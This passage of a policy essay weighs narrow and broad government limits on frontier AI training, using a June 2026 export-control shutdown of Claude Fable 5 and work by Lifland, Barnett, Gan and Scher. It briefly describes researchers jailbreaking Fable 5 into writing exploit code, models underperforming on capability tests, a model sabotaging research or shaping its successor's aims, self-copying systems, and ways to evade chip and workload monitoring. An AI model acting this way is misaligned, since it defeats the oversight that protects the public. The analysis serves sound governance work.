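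Better methods could make the remaining 5 per cent much more productive. The government would therefore measure the models' capabilities and adjust the shares if progress was too fast. Lifland and colleagues suggest using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, plus some private tests that companies can't train for. A company could still hold back its best model or run it in a way that understates its abilities, so evaluators would need access to internal versions.

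The alternative to compute shares is to bar companies from using a model for AI research until some time, perhaps nine months, after its training ends. This resembles Amodei's waiting period but is several times longer. The delay would leave companies with noticeably weaker research assistants and postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims. Auditors would have to decide which conversations with a model count as AI research, and an engineer could easily present a training problem as ordinary programming.

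Lifland and colleagues would ideally cap the level of risk. Independent assessors would examine each company's safety case, a structured argument that its work is acceptably safe, and might require the company to keep existential risk from that work below 1 per cent a month. A company could then advance quickly where it had good evidence of safety, and it would have a reason to prefer safer methods even if they were ten times less efficient. The example limit is hardly cautious, since a constant risk of 1 per cent a month adds up to about 11 per cent over a year.

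No one can measure such a risk nearly that precisely. Two competent assessors might differ by a factor of ten, and a government could pressure them to favour a friendly company. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that malicious or incompetent officials could undermine this option more easily than the others. Altman says that OpenAI already writes safety cases before reinforcement-learning runs that it expects to increase capability significantly, so assessors would have documents to start from.

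### From narrow to broad

The table ranks the measures by how much harmless training or research each would stop, starting with those that stop none. The order is approximate, because a measure's rank can depend heavily on a single number. A compute cap far above today's largest runs would stop almost nobody, and a nine-month wait is much more restrictive than a 14-day one.

| Measure | What it stops | Yardstick | Who checks | Likely evasion |
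|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly | Conduct inside the company | Outside experts | The company withholds or redacts records |
| Chip register and location checks | Nothing directly | Number and place of chips | Governments or inspectors | Smuggling; stolen keys; disconnected chips |
| Workload checks | Undeclared training | Computation, memory or outputs | Inspectors | Training hidden among answers; secret clusters |
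| Compute threshold as a trigger | Nothing, if the developer meets its duties | Training FLOP | A regulator, such as the European Commission | Distillation; more inference; split runs |
| 14-day or 60- to 90-day wait | One use of a new model | Days since training | Nobody outside Anthropic at present; possibly evaluators under a law | Use of the previous model; relabelled research |
| Capability threshold with safeguards | Models whose protection lags behind | Tests of capability and safety | Agencies or licensed testers | Underperformance in tests |
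| Maximum risk level | Work that assessors judge too risky | Safety cases | Independent assessors | Overconfident arguments; political pressure |
| Altman and Brockman's ceiling | Models above an agreed level without sufficient safeguards | Perplexity and other tests | Not specified | Gains that perplexity does not register |
| Nine-month age limit | AI research with recent models | Age of the model | Auditors | Research disguised as ordinary programming |
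| Compute shares of 70 and 25 per cent | Most private research and training | Share of compute | Auditors | False customers; more efficient secret work |
| Compute cap | All runs above a size | Training FLOP | Inspectors | Better methods; runs on unregistered chips |
| All compute to outside customers | All improvement of frontier models | Share of compute | Auditors | False customers |
| Inference-only chips | Nearly all frontier training for about ten years | Chip design and production | States that control the supply chain | Old chips kept in secret |

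Broad measures tend to need simpler judgements. An auditor can more easily confirm that a company does no training at all than decide whether a particular experiment is safety research. This is why Lifland and colleagues think the American government could order a pause with little preparation, while their preferred limit on risk would take longer to build. A government in a hurry will therefore find the broadest measures easiest to adopt, even if it would have chosen a narrower one with another year to prepare.

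## When targeted controls count as unavailable

A government that argues for a broad suspension will say that it has no narrower measure to use. It may mean that nobody has invented one, or only that the legislature voted one down. Premise 3, that no narrower measure available in time would reduce the danger about as much, is much stronger in the first case. Sometimes the obstacle to a targeted control also blocks the suspension.

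| Why the control is unavailable | It supports a suspension if | It defeats a suspension too if |
|---|---|---|
| It does not exist | A suspension can do without the missing technique | The danger comes from models that already exist |
| Nobody can verify it | Inspectors can tell that a cluster is training but not what the run will produce | Inspectors cannot find the chips |
| It has no legal basis | Officials have power over training as such | Both measures need the same missing statute |
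| It cannot be ready in time | A suspension can start before the danger arrives, and others can finish the control meanwhile | A suspension takes just as long to prepare |
| Those who must adopt it refuse | The same people would accept a suspension | The same people can block both |

A targeted control that sometimes fails is still available. Classifiers miss some jailbreaks, for example, but a government has to compare a suspension with what they achieve. No classifier can restrain a model that a thief runs on his own chips, so classifiers count as unavailable against that danger. A suspension can keep more such models from being trained, though it does nothing about those already copied.

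The most natural reason for a temporary measure is that the targeted control will not be ready in time. Suppose the danger will arrive in 12 months, the targeted control will take 18 months, and a suspension will take 3 months to impose. The suspension can begin in time, and it is long enough if it delays the danger by at least six months. If it takes 15 months to impose because inspectors must first register the chips, it also comes too late. A year without large training runs may delay a dangerous model by much less than a year if researchers keep finding methods that need less compute.

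A suspension can also delay the targeted controls that would make it unnecessary. Developers can use filtering and suppression during pretraining only on new models, and researchers have so far published tests only on small ones. If the suspension covers the training runs needed to test these methods at full size, they will never be ready. Exempting those runs solves this problem but makes inspection harder, because inspectors must check which runs qualify.

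### The Fable 5 order of June 2026

In June 2026 an American government order aimed at one group of users led to a shutdown for everybody. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending software. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report.

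At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models to a foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Americans could still use both models.

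Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that part of the difficulty is that many requests come from other companies' software, such as sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents, which may be serving foreign staff. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic shut off both models for all customers. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) published the log of a script that messaged Fable 5 about once a minute. The script got its first refusal at 9:59 that evening, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

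Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, shutting off Fable 5 would have done little to hinder attackers, though Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cites anonymous sources for another possible motive behind the directive, a fear that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the bypass.

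The government let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June. Four days later, it lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Customers around the world regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

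Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained of refusals to basic biology questions.

The order depended on a quick and reliable check of nationality, which did not exist, so a restriction on some users became a shutdown for all. Nationality was also a poor indicator of danger, since an American who knew the technique could misuse it as easily as a foreigner. The better classifier matched the danger far more closely and was ready in under three weeks. Supporters of a training suspension can fairly cite this as a case where a broad measure held until a more targeted one replaced it. Opponents can answer that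 Anthropic might have built the classifier just as fast with the model still on sale.

But the order only stopped people from using two finished models. Anthropic remained free to train others, so the case is not a precedent for suspending training. At most, the order might have slowed Anthropic's research by keeping foreign employees away from its best models. This kind of shutdown is also unusually easy to impose and reverse, because the company holds the weights and can cut off customers in an evening. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, Lutnick's letter would have had almost no effect.

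The dispute also showed how a targeted rule can become a broad one. Anthropic believes that no company can yet make a model entirely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that a government recall of every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt essentially all new releases by leading companies. Before a government calls such a rule targeted, it should check that at least one developer could comply.

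### Who can lawfully stop a training run

The Commerce Department acted under export law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department can send a company a private letter "informing" it that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, and has often done so for chip sales to China. Nobody outside the government had seen it use such a letter to control access to an AI model.

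Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law reaches as far as the letter did. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied to foreign nationals from every country. It also treated access to a model as an export, although a user who types a question receives an answer and never sees the weights or the code. In 2016 the department itself wrote that potential access to a technology does not "release" it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

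The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The Harvard essay answers by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Programmers can sometimes do this, but the rules still don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar argument against the order.

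Even if the courts accepted the department's reading, the department could not use export law to stop a domestic training run. The law applies when somebody sends or releases a technology to a foreigner, and a run carried out by American staff in Texas involves no such transfer. The department could require licences for foreign researchers who handle the weights, since their access is probably a release in the legal sense, according to the essay. A laboratory might lose many of its staff as a result, but it could continue training.

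Other US legal powers don't fill the gap. The Institute for Law & AI concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) that a comprehensive system for licensing the creation of frontier models would probably need substantial new legislation. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) states that no agency has the authority to license models. In May 2026, Ball and Frazier found in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration could not even require companies to submit models for vetting, and they proposed a voluntary scheme.

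An executive order of 2 June, quoted by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, said it did not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent its letter, which R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the same preclearance regime that the order had disclaimed. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

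The closest federal law has come to regulating AI training was a requirement to report it. President Biden's executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make companies disclose when they were training powerful models and how they protected that training. President Trump revoked the order. LawAI thinks other parts of the Act could support some regulation of AI chips and of how models are created. A president who used them to halt training would be relying on an untested reading, as Lutnick did with export law.

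The European Commission has a firmer legal basis for acting against a finished model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and ask the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a company that ignores the request. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it does not expressly give the Commission the power to halt a training run.

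The European Commission may still learn of a training run early, since a developer must notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The threat of exclusion from the European market may also deter a company from training a model it could not sell there, but a company willing to give up European customers could train it anyway.

| | United States | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
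| Main instrument | Export-control letter to one company | AI Act, applied to all general-purpose models |
| What officials can stop | Transfers to foreigners; possibly access by them | Sale and supply in the EU |
| Published criteria | None for the Fable 5 order | Yes, in the Act |
| Maximum fine | Set by export law | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to halt training | None that is clear | None that is express |

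Both governments would need new legislation to suspend training, and the same legislation could authorise narrower controls. Neither can therefore argue that it has a legal basis for a suspension but lacks one for targeted controls. The Commission's position is closer to the opposite, since it already has a fairly targeted power over releases and none over training.

A suspension does have one advantage here, because legislators could write it faster. A ban on training runs above a stated size fits on a page, while a licensing law has to set criteria, name an agency and provide for appeals. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* warns that a licensing law must also specify when a developer becomes entitled to a licence, or courts may strike it down for denying due process. The paper proposes letting the agency skip both the usual public consultation on its rules and review by the White House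 regulatory office, so that it could keep up with the technology. If Congress had two weeks to act, it could probably pass the ban but not the licensing law.

### When somebody refuses

In the United States, the largest obstacle at the end of 2026 was President Trump, who opposed binding rules on AI. After the November elections, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, counted the votes needed to pass such rules. Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 250 of 435 House seats. If they all support a bill, they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, which Wiblin thinks is possible. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives, and he doubts they could find that many without weakening the rules until they achieved little.

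A president can veto either a targeted law or a suspension. One who vetoes the targeted law can't cite its absence as a reason for a suspension, because signing it would have made it law. Congress can cite that absence if it passed the law and lost it to the veto, but it would need the same two-thirds majorities to override a veto of the suspension. Opposition to a targeted law therefore supports a suspension only if the same people would accept the suspension.

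Targeted controls might become politically unavailable after a shock. Wiblin expects that an AI disaster, or a near miss worse than the Hugging Face break-in, would draw many less informed legislators into the debate and create demand for a simple campaign message, most likely "ban superintelligence". Interfering with companies could become popular in itself. Legislators might then reject a 200-page licensing bill and pass a ban the same week. Licensing would really be politically unavailable at that point, though mainly because nobody had prepared a version that legislators could adopt quickly.

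Wiblin also identifies measures that could pass sooner, partly because presidents find it hard to veto the annual defence bill and other laws that fund the government. One would require companies to secure their model weights before they train more powerful models. It would stop training only at companies that had failed to protect their models. Wiblin believes that almost nobody in Congress is content to let China steal companies' models.

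A company's refusal to cooperate is usually a weaker reason than a rival state's to count targeted controls as unavailable, because a state with the necessary legal power can compel a company. If a rival government will not let foreign inspectors read its laboratories' code and training data, most targeted controls cannot be enforced between states. It might still let inspectors confirm that a data center has no power, which reveals much less.

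### What an inspector has to know

The information argument for broad rules is that inspectors need to learn less to enforce them. An inspector enforcing a ban on all large training runs only has to establish that a large cluster is being used for training. If the ban covers only models that can design pathogens, the inspector must also learn what data and methods the developer is using, and then judge what the model will be able to do, which even its developer cannot reliably predict. This closer inspection also exposes trade secrets and, at some sites, military secrets.

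The argument is sound, but its force depends on how few exceptions the rule allows. If the law forbids all large-scale training, evidence that a cluster is training proves a breach. Once the law lets a weather service train a large model, the same evidence proves nothing until the inspector finds out what the run is for. The work gets harder with each permission:

1. If nobody may use the chips at all, inspectors can check the power supply.
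2. If owners may run models but not train them, inspectors must tell training from inference.
3. If owners may also carry out approved training, inspectors must confirm that the run is the approved one.
4. If owners may train anything that is not dangerous, inspectors must judge the result in advance.

Most serious proposals for a suspension would require the second or third kind of inspection. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) bases his proposal on a treaty drafted by his colleagues at MIRI. The treaty allows inference on existing models, and Barnett would also permit some training, such as small runs or runs in narrow, safe fields. His last resort is to switch off the chips while inspectors from rival states watch, because people would then lose the use of existing models. A suspension mild enough to be acceptable therefore loses much of its advantage in information.

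Barnett goes further and claims that governments need "largely the same" infrastructure to steer or slow AI development as to halt it. A state that wants developers to use certain safety techniques, or to take more care in some kinds of research, must be able to monitor training inside its borders. If it fears falling behind, it must also be able to check that its rivals are doing the same. Both tasks begin with finding the chips, gathering them where inspectors can visit, and detecting tampering with the monitoring equipment. He makes an exception for governments that accept much less assurance. Rules that rely on legal liability, or on companies reporting their own test results, may not need comprehensive monitoring of training runs.

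If Barnett is right, a government that can't verify targeted controls on training usually can't verify a suspension either. The information argument then applies only to a government that has the common infrastructure but can't judge what a particular run will produce. This is a much narrower set of cases than the argument first seems to cover. For example, an international inspectorate might know where nearly all the large clusters are and still have no test that predicts dangerous abilities.

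Barnett's claim fits controls on training better than controls on use. After Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested them. Testing a classifier requires access to the model and people who know how to attack it, but not a register of chips. A government might therefore be able to verify safeguards on hosted models long before it could verify any limit on training. That would help mainly against misuse by customers.

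The claim is also about what governments need, and Barnett does not compare the costs. Two rules can require the same chip register while one needs ten times as many inspectors. The requirements they share are also easier to build within one country than between rival countries, because a domestic regulator can use tax records, court orders and employees who report violations.

### How the option could disappear

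Barnett mainly asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI at all, that is, to stop or limit its development if they came to believe it posed unacceptable risks. He lists 15 pathways by which restraint could become more expensive, more intrusive or impossible, and rates how easily a government could reverse each one.

| Barnett's rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling; development of catastrophically dangerous models; release of such models; release of autonomous models |
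| Difficult to reverse | Loss of track of existing chips; loss of track of new chip production; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; refusal of international inspection; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

The chips are the most practical concern. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so it is easy to find. But a secret project needs only a certain number of chips, however many exist worldwide. If inspectors account for 98 per cent of 20 million chips, 400,000 remain, more than enough for a very large training run. Smuggled chips leave few records, and governments may not want to declare those in military sites. A state that expects a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand.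 Barnett thinks new chips will be much easier to track, because so few factories make them.

Barnett rates subversion of the monitoring equipment as reversible. But while states distrust the equipment, they may have to demand to see everything every cluster is doing, or switch the chips off. Both are more costly or intrusive than the planned monitoring.

A developer could also evade the limit on training itself by spreading one run over many clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted cluster size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but each of these measures would affect more ordinary computing.

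Algorithmic progress has the same effect more gradually. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model now takes 100 times the compute a cap allows. A developer could train it under the cap after about four years and two months at the low estimate, or less than 14 months at the high one. If the trend continued until a single consumer graphics card were enough, no limit on compute would work.

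Barnett therefore believes that any restraint lasting more than a few months would require some restrictions on research. Governments might track and regularly interview the relatively small number of people able to advance the frontier. That would fail if the researchers moved to a country that refused to cooperate, or if AI systems could do the research without them.

Eight of the pathways can lead directly to what Barnett calls a catastrophically dangerous model. His definition includes models that could do catastrophic harm, substantially help to build one that would, or be modified to do either. Once a developer has trained such a model, a ban on training is no longer sufficient. Governments would have to watch even small clusters, because a few chips are enough to run the model.

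Deleting the model would not reassure a rival state. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a cheap portable drive, and training normally leaves copies on many machines. Barnett considers verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If someone publishes the weights, or releases a system that can copy itself and acquire its own computers, he doubts that even extreme measures would recover them. He mentions a RAND study of such measures, which include shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses.

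Politics could make targeted controls unavailable while they are still technically possible. People may come to depend on AI at work and in their private lives, investors will have bet on continued progress, and companies will lobby to protect that progress. Rival states may reject inspection, although Barnett notes that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive checks on nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. A war between the United States and China would end even basic talks and give each side another reason to build faster.

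These pathways mostly rule out targeted controls on training as well as a suspension, because both depend on knowing where the chips are. They don't show that a state should suspend training now, and Barnett doesn't claim they do. He recommends that governments track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, develop monitoring technology, collect information from developers and begin diplomacy. He says these measures do not amount to a halt.

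He defends acting early because nobody can identify the points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before a model is trained what abilities it will have. This is a good argument for preparations that impose little burden, but it is less convincing for burdensome measures, because unknown thresholds would be an equally good reason to act in any year. Some of his preparations are themselves burdensome. He suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and directing those buyers to cloud services instead, which would make universities and small companies more dependent on a few large firms.

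### Pleading one's own neglect

A state may lack targeted controls because it never tried to build them. In its 1997 judgment on the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros dams, the International Court of Justice rejected a similar plea from Hungary, which had abandoned its part of a joint project on the Danube and claimed ecological necessity. The court found that Hungary had not shown such a necessity and could not have relied on one anyway, because it had helped to bring the situation about. That rule protects the other party to a treaty. Applied strictly to AI, it would prevent a state that had neglected targeted controls from using their absence to justify suspending training. Developers would be spared a burden, but the public would be left exposed to a danger because of neglect that was not its fault.

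The fairer answer depends on whether the state can still correct its failure. If a control takes two years to build and the government has wasted the past two years, the control is unavailable today, even if officials are to blame. If the government could adopt the control this week but chooses not to, a narrower measure is available and premise 3 is false. For instance, a president who vetoes a licensing law can't then suspend all training on the ground that the country has no licensing law.

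The American record before the Fable 5 order contains both kinds of failure. In May 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded an export rule that would have created a control category for model weights. The government also dropped the Biden administration's plan for regular reports on frontier models, which Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Officials could have restored that duty quickly, but training staff and testing procedures would have taken much longer. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) notes that the government missed its own deadline that summer for a framework to prevent such crises. Just Security observes that unless the government accepts broader safety rules, Commerce may have only private, one-off orders to use.

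*Radical Optionality*, an essay by Winter and Bullock, makes the fullest case for preparing before the need is clear. They see a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, but are deeply uncertain how. They argue that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that the institutions to provide it take years to build. If officials wait until the risks and benefits are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". They expect an unprepared government to regulate more harshly and less competently, and to need more heavy-handed measures in an emergency than a better-informed one would.

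Besides the reporting rules and whistleblower protections, they want governments to set voluntary security standards for AI laboratories, hire more experts than current laws require, and form a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies. The United Kingdom gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of CAISI, its American counterpart, but they think even the British institute gets far too little.

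They also favour definitions that an agency can revise. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, but the threshold would soon have been out of date anyway, because a few months later DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1.

Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on these measures. They argue that even if a measure had a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing, the remaining chance of improving such an important transition would justify the money. That reasoning is easier to accept for money than for political attention, since a legislature can pass only so many laws, and by their count Congress enacted just 27 in 2023.

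The most likely objection is that officials who acquire new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that information, staff and testing are hard to abuse, and that elected bodies can supervise the officials who have them. They leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of the danger of abuse. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026, in which the government seemed to them to be punishing a domestic company with powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies.

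Because of this caution, a government that adopted every concrete proposal in the essay would know far more about a dangerous training run but still have no clear power to stop it. In an emergency, officials might stretch some other law to cover the case, as the Commerce Department did in June. A statute passed beforehand could give them a limited power, with published criteria and a right of appeal, so they wouldn't have to choose between improvising and doing nothing. On the night it shut off Fable 5, Anthropic asked for something similar, but only for releases, saying that government should be able to block unsafe ones through a transparent process set out in law. A power over training would have to go further.

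## Whether a suspension would reduce the danger

Premise 2 is that a suspension would materially reduce the danger. A slight reduction would satisfy the suitability step, but a government should want more than that before it stops a whole class of training. The value of a suspension depends on how much time it actually gains and what people do with that time, because a suspension doesn't make any existing model safer.

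### What people could do with the time

During a suspension, safety researchers could work on making models pursue the aims their developers intend, understanding what happens inside a model, and improving tests. Defenders could repair software or prepare for new diseases before a model arrives that makes attacks easier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes the argument that society needs time to "harden" around new levels of capability. Governments could hire inspectors, pass laws and finish the targeted controls they lack.

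*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), an economic model of AI development, distinguishes the danger of using existing models from the danger of training stronger ones with unknown properties. A suspension removes the danger from training while it lasts. Existing models stay in use and remain dangerous until somebody learns to make them safer. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that each danger makes up half of the total when development runs at full speed.

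In both papers, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger of every later model. The table applies the learning equation in *Agreements Have a Clock* to four ways a developer could divide its computing power.

| Share of compute spent on safety research | Time to halve the danger at a given level of capability |
|---|---|
| None; all of it serves customers | 16 months |
| 5 per cent, as in normal development | 8 months |
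| 55 per cent, because safety work takes over the chips used for capability research | 3.7 months |
| All of it | 2.9 months |

These times are illustrative. They are fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgement of how far strict regulation would reduce the risk, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The comparison between the rows is more useful. Researchers would learn about four times as fast in a pause that moves research chips to safety work as in one that gives every chip to customers. Lifland and colleagues would enforce their simplest option by giving every chip to customers.

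A short pause would achieve little in this scenario. The final AI model is about 57 times too dangerous for a ceiling of roughly 1 per cent risk a month, so researchers must halve the danger nearly six times. That takes at least 17 months even if they use every chip. Gan finds that a country that can tolerate finishing a year late could still meet the ceiling, but only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as assumed.

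### How better methods erode a compute cap

As methods improve, a fixed cap on training compute restrains developers less each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100 times the permitted amount, and better methods divide the requirement by r each year. The requirement falls to the cap after

ln 100 ÷ ln r years.

Barnett cites a range of 3 to 60, which gives about 4.2 years (4.61 ÷ 1.10) at the low end and 1.1 years (4.61 ÷ 4.09) at the high end.

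The figure of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied only pretraining, using models from 2012 to 2023. The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher, who is also the first author of the MIRI treaty, used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that combines ten tests. For each of a range of scores on the index, Scher tracked the least compute anyone had used to train a model that reached it.

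The results ranged from a twofold fall a year at one score to a 30,000-fold fall at another. The weighted average was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60, and the median was 16-fold. One critic called the method unreliable and blamed two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so those two models do not explain the high figures. Scher's overall estimate is 20, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

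Scher measured how fast developers catch up with an ability that some model already has, which they can do partly by distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that distillation makes existing abilities cheaper to reproduce but does not by itself take developers beyond the best model anyone has trained. The higher rates are therefore appropriate for a government that wants to stop the spread of hacking skills that GPT-6 Astra already has. They are probably too high for one that wants to prevent superintelligence, because no superintelligence exists yet for developers to distill.

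Other estimates fall in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central figure of 6, with a range from 1 to 50 depending on the family of models. Epoch AI's best guess is 10, with a likely range of 2 to 50.

A cap on the size of training runs may also slow the improvement of methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Earlier work had estimated that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but the team could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales. They attribute most of the rest to a few innovations that help more as training runs grow, above all the transformer. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage over the older design in these experiments rose from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to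 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If most progress depends on larger runs, a cap would hold back some of it.

Epoch AI converts this result into a 2.23-fold improvement per year at 10²³ FLOP. But none of the experiments used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure depends on extending a trend across five powers of ten. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better data or post-training. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, and points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

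Without a suspension, developers would also use more compute each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth at about fivefold a year for the largest training runs. The table therefore compares, with and without a cap, the time until somebody can train the dangerous model. It assumes a cap equal to the largest run at the start. In the last column, restrictions on research make methods improve half as fast.

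| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Basis | No cap | Cap | Delay from the cap | Cap and research at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, converted by Epoch AI | 1.9 years | 5.7 years | 3.8 years | 11.5 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.7 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.4 years | 2.6 years | 1.2 years | 5.1 years |
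| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.2 years | 2.0 years | 10 months | 4.0 years |
| 20-fold | Scher's overall estimate | 1.0 year | 1.5 years | 6 months | 3.1 years |
| 60-fold | Scher's weighted average | 10 months | 1.1 years | 4 months | 2.2 years |

The objection is therefore serious but not decisive. A cap gains years at the low rates but only months at the high ones, where most progress comes from better methods anyway. A cap well below today's largest runs, as in the MIRI treaty, would gain more time, with each tenfold reduction adding about 2.1 years at the 3-fold annual rate but less than 7 months at the 60-fold rate.

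When progress is fast, restricting research helps more than lowering the cap, because it slows the improvements in methods that erode the cap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives two reasons why states could probably restrict research for a while: researchers need compute to test their ideas, and few people can advance the frontier. Under the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, officials would also test the medium-sized models that developers may still train with permission, to see how far methods had improved despite the restrictions. They could then lower the cap.

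AI systems that do research could undo all of this. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models what happens if compute grows more slowly and researchers have less of it for experiments. In its example, the slowdown causes a four-year delay, from 2029 to 2033, in the arrival of AI that succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a person a month. But the forecast assumes that AI does not set off a rapid cycle of software improvement, which is less safe to assume now that AI is speeding up work at Anthropic. Epoch AI's article puts the chance that automated research would make methods 100,000 times as efficient in one year at about 15 per cent. At that speed, a hundredfold gap would close in about five months. A suspension that lets companies use their existing models for AI research therefore permits the work most likely to defeat it.

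### The jump when training resumes

During a ban on training, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas. Developers could use all of them at once when the ban ended, a problem known as compute overhang. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which reviews a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, explains that gradual progress lets people find and correct faults in relatively simple models, whereas after a sudden jump they would face a far stronger model with no experience of anything in between.

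Under the equations in Gan's model, a 12-month pause delays a developer by only about five months, because its stock of chips keeps growing during the pause. The model assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. Without a pause, the developer needs 18 months to get from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. After a 12-month pause, the same progress takes only about 11 months, so the developer finishes after about 23 months.

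The final model still arrives later than it would have without a pause, which gives researchers an extra year to prepare, but they have less time with the intermediate models. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how much they learn during it compared with what they would have learned from more time with those models.

A government can also prevent the sprint. Gan calculates that a developer that starts a year late can develop at its originally planned pace with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, and devote the difference to safety research. The ban then delays every stage by the full 12 months. This works only if the rules limit the speed of development after the ban. A ban that expires without such limits risks the jump that critics fear.

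Another remedy is to stop the stock of training chips from growing, as the hardwired pause would. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let factories keep making these chips, so whoever resumed training would have a much larger stock to use.

Ideas accumulate less predictably than chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that some innovations help small models little or not at all but help large models a lot. Researchers limited to small runs would collect many methods without knowing which ones work at full size. The first large run after the suspension might perform worse than expected, or it might combine several improvements that nobody had tested together. That uncertainty is another reason to resume training in steps.

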